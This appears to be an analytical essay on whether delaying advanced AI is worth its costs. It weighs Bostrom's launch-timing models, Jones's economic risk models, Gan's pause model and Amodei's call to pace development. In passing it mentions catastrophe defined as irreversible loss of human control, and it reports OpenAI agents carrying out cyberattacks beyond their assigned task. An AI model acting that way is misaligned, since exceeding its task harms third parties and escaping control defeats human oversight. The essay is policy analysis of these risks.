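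He also models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous her system is. She starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 per cent. She runs a test each time safety work reduces the risk by a fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40 per cent. A pass lowers her estimate to about 24 per cent and a failure raises it to about 64. She does better by deciding in advance how to respond to results than by fixing a launch date, because she can launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This only helps if she lets the results decide whether she launches.

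### The old, the sick and the young

An average delay hides a sharp conflict between people of different ages. When the basic formula is applied to individuals, with the 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, someone with eight years left to live does best if the launch happens today, while someone with 60 years left does best if it happens in nearly 13 years. The formula understates the best wait for a young person, because it assumes a constant risk of death and hers is tiny for the next few decades.

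Bostrom argues that society should launch earlier if it gives priority to people who are badly off. The sick, the old and the very poor have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from a success, and many of them can't wait for better odds. A policy that gives extra weight to their interests should therefore accept a shorter delay than the models imply.

It is less obvious that the old are badly off, since they have already had long lives. Bostrom rejects the view that living much past 70 adds little to a person's life. Someone who held that view would give priority to the young and favour a much longer delay. Bostrom thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are so often ill, lonely or in pain, which superintelligence is supposed to change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at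 most one month of their last year in exchange for excellent health.

The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living. But the full-cup view can also be a claim about fairness, which the study doesn't address. In Bostrom's example of fairness, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get the only dose of a drug. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim, and that seems right, but their lives would be equally short without the drug. By contrast, if a launch goes wrong, an 80-year-old dies at 80 and a 20-year-old at 20. Many people would think the 20-year-old has lost much more, even if they would also spend a great deal to keep the 80-year-old alive.

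The young person's claim also has an advantage, because the young person is only asking not to be endangered, while the old person is asking to be rescued. Giving priority to the worse off doesn't remove this advantage, but the advantage matters less when the old person is certain to die soon and the added risk to the young person is very small.

Family ties might reduce the conflict. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren may prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

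### Future people and other things people value

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, finds it striking that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive now. Bostrom became known partly for arguing that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent enormous numbers of future lives. In a 2003 paper, he showed that even a very long delay could, in theory, be worth it if it made extinction less likely. Häggström accuses him of a "motte-and-bailey tactic", meaning he makes a bold claim and can retreat to a modest one when challenged. Readers will conclude that they should hurry, and Bostrom can say he was only working out what follows from one moral view.

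Bostrom gave a similar answer in the online discussion. He doesn't think only the interests of existing people matter, but he thinks they should carry some weight in a more complicated view, and that it is worth knowing what they imply. He added that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who might live in the distant future. Other readers objected that someone can care less about future people without being indifferent to human extinction, and that hardly anyone is indifferent to it.

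They have a point, because even a little concern for the future changes the result considerably. One reader asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. In the example with a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would give up about 91 of their 910 years. They would launch after nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the chance of extinction would be 6 per cent instead of 19. Near the best date, a longer delay reduces the present generation's life expectancy fairly little and the risk a lot, so people who care only slightly about later generations should wait about twice as long.

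The models also leave out much of what existing people want. In the discussion, one critic listed wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world one can understand. Häggström doubts that most people would take the gamble. If they were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would find the question ridiculous rather than name even 1 per cent. He may be wrong about people who are dying, and neither he nor Bostrom cites a survey. If he is right about everyone else, a planner who launched anyway would override their wishes for the sake of their life expectancy. The surgery analogy would then fail at an important point, because a surgeon needs the patient's agreement. Häggström would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

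Some readers thought the paper also underrates the worst outcomes. In its models a failed launch kills everyone, which leaves out outcomes worse than death. If a small group used superintelligence to dominate everyone else, people might live very long lives in servitude. Other readers questioned whether everyone would receive the therapies. Both possibilities make a launch less attractive, though how much less is unclear, and waiting helps only if it makes them less likely.

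### The people who die during a pause

Supporters of faster development have the opposite complaint. In the same discussion, one of them argued that people who call for a pause avoid facing what billions of people now alive, including their own parents, would lose. He also objected to the term "forgone benefit", arguing that if a regulation delays a cure until after his cancer kills him, the result for him is the same as if someone had killed him in a more ordinary way.

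He is right about the size of the loss, which is why v should be 1 for a cure, but the size of the loss alone doesn't permit anyone to endanger other people to prevent it. Another reader answered that when a scientist retires a year before she would have found a cure, nobody says she harmed her future patients. The first reader replied that it is different when a government forces willing scientists to stop. It is, but the government may still be right to stop them if their work endangers enough other people, and the first reader acknowledged that his case for speed depends largely on that danger being low.

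He also argues against people who would reject even a low risk for the sake of future generations. If every possible future person counts as much as a living one, the 8 billion people alive today hardly affect the total. He finds that unacceptable whatever the risk. This is a strong objection to counting future people in full, but it does not apply to someone who would give up only a tenth of her life expectancy for them.

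Delays can also do more harm than the models imply. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later calls for caution, or move the work to less careful countries or to military programmes. Better chips could accumulate during the pause, making progress sudden and more dangerous when development resumed. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a very intrusive state. A pause might also become permanent because governments never feel ready to end it or because the public turns against the technology.

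The last danger, that the pause becomes permanent, is the easiest to quantify. In the running example, life expectancy is 700 years if the launch happens now, 910 if it happens after 9.4 years and 40 if it never happens. Waiting is therefore better than launching now as long as the chance of a permanent pause is below about 24 per cent. That margin is fairly comfortable, but it would be narrower if waiting gained less. If safety research reduced the risk by only 5 per cent a year, a wait of about nine years would raise life expectancy to only 774 years, and a 10 per cent chance of a permanent pause would roughly cancel the gain.

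### How much depends on longer lives

The case for haste depends heavily on the assumption that AI would stop people from ageing. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the best delay in the running example would be about 19 years instead of 9.4. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, it would be about 11 years instead of eight months. People would still be risking the 40 years they have left, but for a gain of 20 years instead of 1,360. Someone who expects AI to cure several major diseases but not ageing should therefore be much more patient than Bostrom's tables suggest.

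How quickly the therapies follow the launch matters less. If they arrived ten years after it, the average person could expect about 1,100 years from a successful launch instead of 1,400, but the best delay would hardly change, because each year of waiting would still push the therapies back by a year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the ten-year lag would lengthen the best delay by about three years. A slow rollout is therefore a weaker objection to Bostrom than it first appears, though it means that even an immediate launch would not save many of the people who are dying now.

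Today's medical AI is a poor guide to whether the assumption about ageing is true. AI systems predict the shapes of proteins and suggest candidate drugs, which can shorten the early stages of research. Candidates still have to go through trials in patients, and most fail. No existing treatment, developed with or without AI, comes close to giving a 70-year-old the death rate of a 20-year-old. Bostrom is writing about much more capable systems, so the 1,400 years depends on an untested assumption about what those systems could do. He doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people all over the world.

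Medicine could also improve during the delay, either without AI or with narrower systems that are not dangerous. Bostrom agrees that this could change the answer a great deal. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. People would die at today's rate for the first five years, but the other 45 would bring only about as many deaths as four and a half years do now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which one reader called "a glaring omission". The omission matters for necessity because a narrower medical system would be another milder option, and the timing models compare only different launch dates for the same dangerous system.

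## Economic and scientific gains lost to slower or narrower development

Slower AI development would delay economic growth as well as cures. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones works out how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. His yearly risk figures are hypothetical, and he aims to find out which assumptions the answer depends on rather than to settle whether anyone should stop AI.

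### How much risk growth can justify

Jones considers a case in which AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone. Americans value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at roughly $10 million, so a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. A 1 per cent risk is therefore as bad for people as losing 6 per cent of their consumption. Another year of AI raises their consumption by 10 per cent, so it is worth the risk. If the risk were 2 per cent, the equivalent loss would be 12 per cent and they should stop at once.

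If they continue, they get richer, and a year of life becomes worth more than six years' consumption. At a 1 per cent risk, they should stop when it is worth ten. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which Jones represents by a number γ in his formula for how good a year of life is:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption, with the average American's set at 1. Being dead counts as 0, and ū is a constant that makes a year at today's consumption worth 6. (When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + ln c.) The table shows what a year is worth at higher levels of consumption.

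| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6 | 6 |
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Ten times today's | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 |

If γ is 2, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. People should then use the AI for only four and a half years, which makes them 57 per cent richer with a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If γ is 1, they should use it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one-in-three risk of extinction.

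Jones prefers values of γ above 1. At 1 or below, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. That conclusion is hard to accept, but rejecting it doesn't show that the right value is 2.

The result also depends on how rich a person is. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American. A 2 per cent risk is then as bad for her as losing 5 per cent of her consumption, so she should take the gamble that the average American refuses. Someone who consumes twice the average should refuse even a 1 per cent risk. Most people in the world consume less than the average American, so using an American value of life may overstate how cautious people are worldwide.

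But the poor gain only if the growth reaches them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages might rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI. A poor worker bears the same risk of extinction as everyone else, and may end up poorer if wages collapse.

Extra money is worth less to people the more they already have, which reduces the forgone benefit (B) whether or not pure benefits can justify harm. Lowering the benefit weight (v) for this reason as well would count the same effect twice.

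### Longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones assumes that adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate may also halve. The table gives the highest risk at which adopting AI still increases total welfare.

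| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, infinite consumption raises the value of a year from 6 to 7, which on its own would justify a risk of one in seven. The limit is only half that because, in this model, ordinary growth would eventually provide half of that gain anyway.

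Halving the death rate matters far more than higher incomes because it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. So with γ at 2 or 3, most of the case for taking a large risk rests on longer lives. Someone who expects AI to make people rich but not to extend their lives should accept a risk of about 2 to 5 per cent.

With γ at 2, discounting the future less lowers the limit for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because more is at stake if humanity dies out. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting less instead raises the limit from about 30 to 91 per cent, because all later generations live longer too. But the 91 per cent figure assumes that people can get the longer lives only by taking the risk now. Over a very long future, they would probably find a safer way.

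### What a year's delay costs

Both models compare adopting AI with doing without it, so they test proportionality. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better while safety research is still lowering the risk, but he doesn't model waiting. *'The AI Dilemma'* (TomHoulden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses. TomHoulden later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

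Jones's second model can also show how far a delay would have to lower the risk of extinction to be worth accepting, although he doesn't use it that way. If AI arrives a year late, people miss one year of the faster growth. Their income in each later year is then nearly 8 per cent lower than it would have been, but it still grows very quickly. The table gives the results, which are approximate upper limits calculated with no extra weight on deaths caused by AI (w = 1).

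| Assumptions | Highest risk if the alternative is no AI | Fall in risk that justifies a one-year delay | Fall in risk that justifies a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01, 10% growth | 35.0% | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| γ = 2, 10% growth | 4.9% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| γ = 2, 10% growth and half the deaths | 29.0% | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |

So delaying AI by a year sacrifices little compared with giving it up altogether, even when AI would be enormously valuable. In the second row, the loss from a year's delay is about a twenty-fifth as large.

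People can also pay for safety directly. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of them. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

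In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1 per cent. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best budget is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, even if people care nothing about future generations. When Jones varies his assumptions across 10 million simulations, the best budget averages 8.1 per cent of GDP.

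But in a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend is zero. It would also be zero in his main example if spending worked only a fifth as well, or if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Even people who value their lives very highly shouldn't pay for protection that barely works, or accept slower growth to get it.

### What a month's delay buys

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models how much a delay might improve safety. In the model, a company divides its computing power among making its AI systems more capable, making them safer and serving customers. The model covers the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of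 human control.

The danger comes partly from running the current model and partly from training a stronger one. A pause removes only the danger from training while it lasts. Meanwhile, safety researchers learn things that make all later models less dangerous. Gan measures cumulative hazard, the sum of the danger in each month. A value of 1.386 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

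A month's pause at the start adds enough knowledge to remove about 8 per cent of the danger still ahead, but it also means running the current model for another month. The value of that month is

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 = 0.117

where 0.0861 is the month's gain in safety knowledge, 1.386 is the hazard still ahead and 0.0024 is the hazard of waiting. The pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent. If the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research during the pause, it learns about twice as fast and the month is worth 0.255.

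A month-long pause helps less the later it comes, and from about month 16 it makes things worse. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. A pause stays worthwhile until month 16.7 if research computing power moves to safety, but becomes harmful from month 14.8 if all of it goes to customers. These dates assume that the danger ends with the 18 months of development. If it continues afterwards, a late pause can be worthwhile because its lessons protect people for longer.

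Gan derives the figure of 0.117 from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the risk at 75 per cent and thinks a strict safety regime would cut it to 40 per cent. He treats that regime as a year's pause and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce the fall. Nobody has measured that productivity, so the figure depends on the group's estimates and is not evidence that pauses work.

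Gan also estimates what customers would lose under a policy that devotes a year entirely to safety research and then repeats the original development path, with all the spare computing power going to safety. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, and so lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. The policy would leave an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe even if safety research were only 69 per cent as productive as in Gan's main estimate.

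A regulator who could be sure that the main estimate is right could choose a policy with a smaller loss to customers, 4.1 per cent, and an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce the sacrifice. Both this loss and the larger one under the other policy are overstated, because they ignore the chance that a catastrophe ends the services, and development at full speed has only a 25 per cent chance of avoiding one.

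### When a slowdown buys little safety

Delaying AI development is a less harmful option only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe. Gan considers a rule that limits computing power for capability research so much that development takes 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. A rule that makes companies do their research with models that are 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points. Patients and customers would lose some of the benefits of AI and face a higher risk.

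An early pause does better even in this extreme case. If the company pauses for a year at the start and learns nothing, the risk falls by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. That result depends on Gan's assumption that rushing does not make each step more dangerous. If it does, the unused computing power could increase the risk.

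Safety research during a pause will usually reduce the risk from AI, but perhaps not by enough to justify the delay. Jones's figures give a rough test for the first month. At γ = 2, a month's delay does about as much harm as a 0.016-percentage-point risk of extinction. If the month's research removes about 8 per cent of the remaining risk, the pause is worthwhile when the risk without a pause is above roughly 0.2 per cent. If the research is a tenth as productive, that threshold rises to about 2 per cent, or about 7 per cent if AI would also halve death rates. In the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimates are 5 to 10 per cent. That range includes the 7 per cent threshold, so a pause may or may not be worthwhile.

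The required sacrifice depends on how much harm slower development would prevent, not on how dangerous AI is overall. Anyone asking others to accept a delay therefore has to explain how researchers would use the time to reduce the risk. The possibility that AI will kill everyone is a reason to look for ways to reduce that risk, but it doesn't show that a delay would do so.

The opposite mistake is to demand proof that a pause will work. A government, like a defender, has to act on the chances that a reasonable person would assign. If a year's pause has an even chance of lowering the risk by 1 point and otherwise achieves nothing, the expected reduction is 0.5 points. That is enough to justify the pause in the second row of the delay table, but may not be enough in the third.

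### Measured and projected gains

Jones assumes 10 per cent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Economists disagree about how likely growth near that rate is. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones find that growth depends partly on bottlenecks, which are tasks that AI can't speed up and that hold back everything else. Tom Davidson finds that automating AI research produces explosive growth only under demanding conditions. Daron Acemoglu expects more modest near-term productivity gains and warns that cost savings are not the same as gains in welfare.

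Acemoglu's warning applies especially to software, where it is easy to measure the wrong thing. Suppose AI lets programmers write twice as much code, but their companies release only 20 per cent more products and customers use them only 5 per cent more. The benefit lost by giving up the tool is then much closer to 5 per cent than to 100. The loss could be larger if the extra code makes existing products more reliable, or smaller if programmers must spend time fixing that code.

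Profits can be a poor guide to how much the public gains from AI. A company that uses AI to take customers from a rival makes more money without making the public better off. But if every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may lead them to pass the savings on to customers, and profits will hardly change even though people gain. So if profits don't rise, that is only weak evidence that AI is useless, and higher profits at one company are weak evidence that society would lose much from a delay.

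When AI makes a scientific discovery, the benefit is how much sooner people can use it. If biologists would have found an enzyme two years later without AI, AI has contributed two years of whatever the enzyme makes possible, which may be nothing until someone turns it into a treatment. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* cites an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, as a sign of how far ahead the leading American companies are. Engineers have used these equations for decades without a solution. Solving the problem a year earlier would please mathematicians and might lead to better methods, but it would not by itself prevent much harm.

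Most measured gains also come from existing models, and a slowdown needn't take those away. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that could last decades, but even they would let people keep using current AI that is safe. They acknowledge that the halt would forgo beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Companies would also keep finding better uses for existing models. Evidence that today's AI is very useful is therefore partly evidence about what a slowdown would preserve. Supporters of speed need evidence about what the next models would add, and most of that evidence is projection.

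### Counting the remainder for narrower systems

The same reasoning applies to narrower systems. If a company builds AI for designing drugs instead of general AI, the public loses only the benefits that general AI would have brought and narrow systems will not.

The table gives an example with invented numbers. Medical gains count in full (v = 1), and gains in wealth and knowledge count half (v = 0.5).

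| Gain | General AI | Narrow systems | Remainder | Weighted remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 40 | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Wealth | 45 | 18 | 27 | 13.5 |
| Knowledge | 15 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 59 | 41 | 24.5 |

Suppose general AI would do an extra expected harm of 12 to people who have threatened no one, and that their harm has a weight of 3, which makes the weighted harm 36. General AI would bring a weighted gain of 70, but people would get most of that from the narrow systems, so the company should weigh the harm against only the remaining 24.5. Since the harm is greater, the company must take the narrower course. Someone who counted the full gain of 70 would wrongly approve the riskier one.

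If the narrower course only postpones general AI, the loss is even smaller. For example, if people miss a fifth of the remainder before a safe general system arrives, the weighted loss is 4.9.

These shares are hard to estimate, and bottlenecks can make narrow systems look better than they are. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with two for design and eight for trials. A narrow system that makes design instantaneous saves two years. A general system that also runs trials twice as fast saves six. The narrow system completely solves its part of the problem but saves only a third as much time as the general one. If regulators or patients limit how fast trials can run, though, the general system may save little more than the narrow one.

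### Amodei's extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants companies to improve their models more slowly, even though doing so would sacrifice some of these benefits.

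The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports the co-founder's belief that "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time on alignment. He sees urgency because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He fears that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

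The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models. Outside evaluators would check that they had done so. People would therefore keep today's models and continue to get better ones, but would get the most powerful ones a year or two later.

On Jones's figures, a two-year delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues report that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, two years of work would have to cut it by about a seventh to justify the delay under the most demanding assumptions. Amodei expects a much larger reduction, so his proposal is easily justified if he is right about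 what researchers could do in that time.

Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei claims things will go well if everyone does their job but doesn't argue for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that researchers will be able to align superintelligent AI with high confidence in only a year or two. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China, whereas Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

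Lifland's pessimism about what two years would achieve supports the opposite conclusion, that no slowdown is worth the lost growth and cures, only if each further year would also achieve little. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent and research removes a hundredth of it each year, or about 0.1 percentage points. With γ at 2, that reduction is too small to justify waiting if AI would bring growth and also halve death rates. But if AI would bring only growth, the risk is above the 4.9 per cent limit, so people should not go ahead yet. If research progresses slowly at first and much faster later, a short delay could be a waste even though a long one would be worthwhile.

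The best-known opponents object mainly to losing ground to a rival. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei shares part of Trump's worry. He doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he would restrict China's access to advanced chips.

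This objection is strongest against a slowdown by one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Gan uses figures from the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and a rival's catch-up time at about a year. On either estimate, the United States would lose its lead if it took two extra years, unless China also slowed down or American restrictions held China back.
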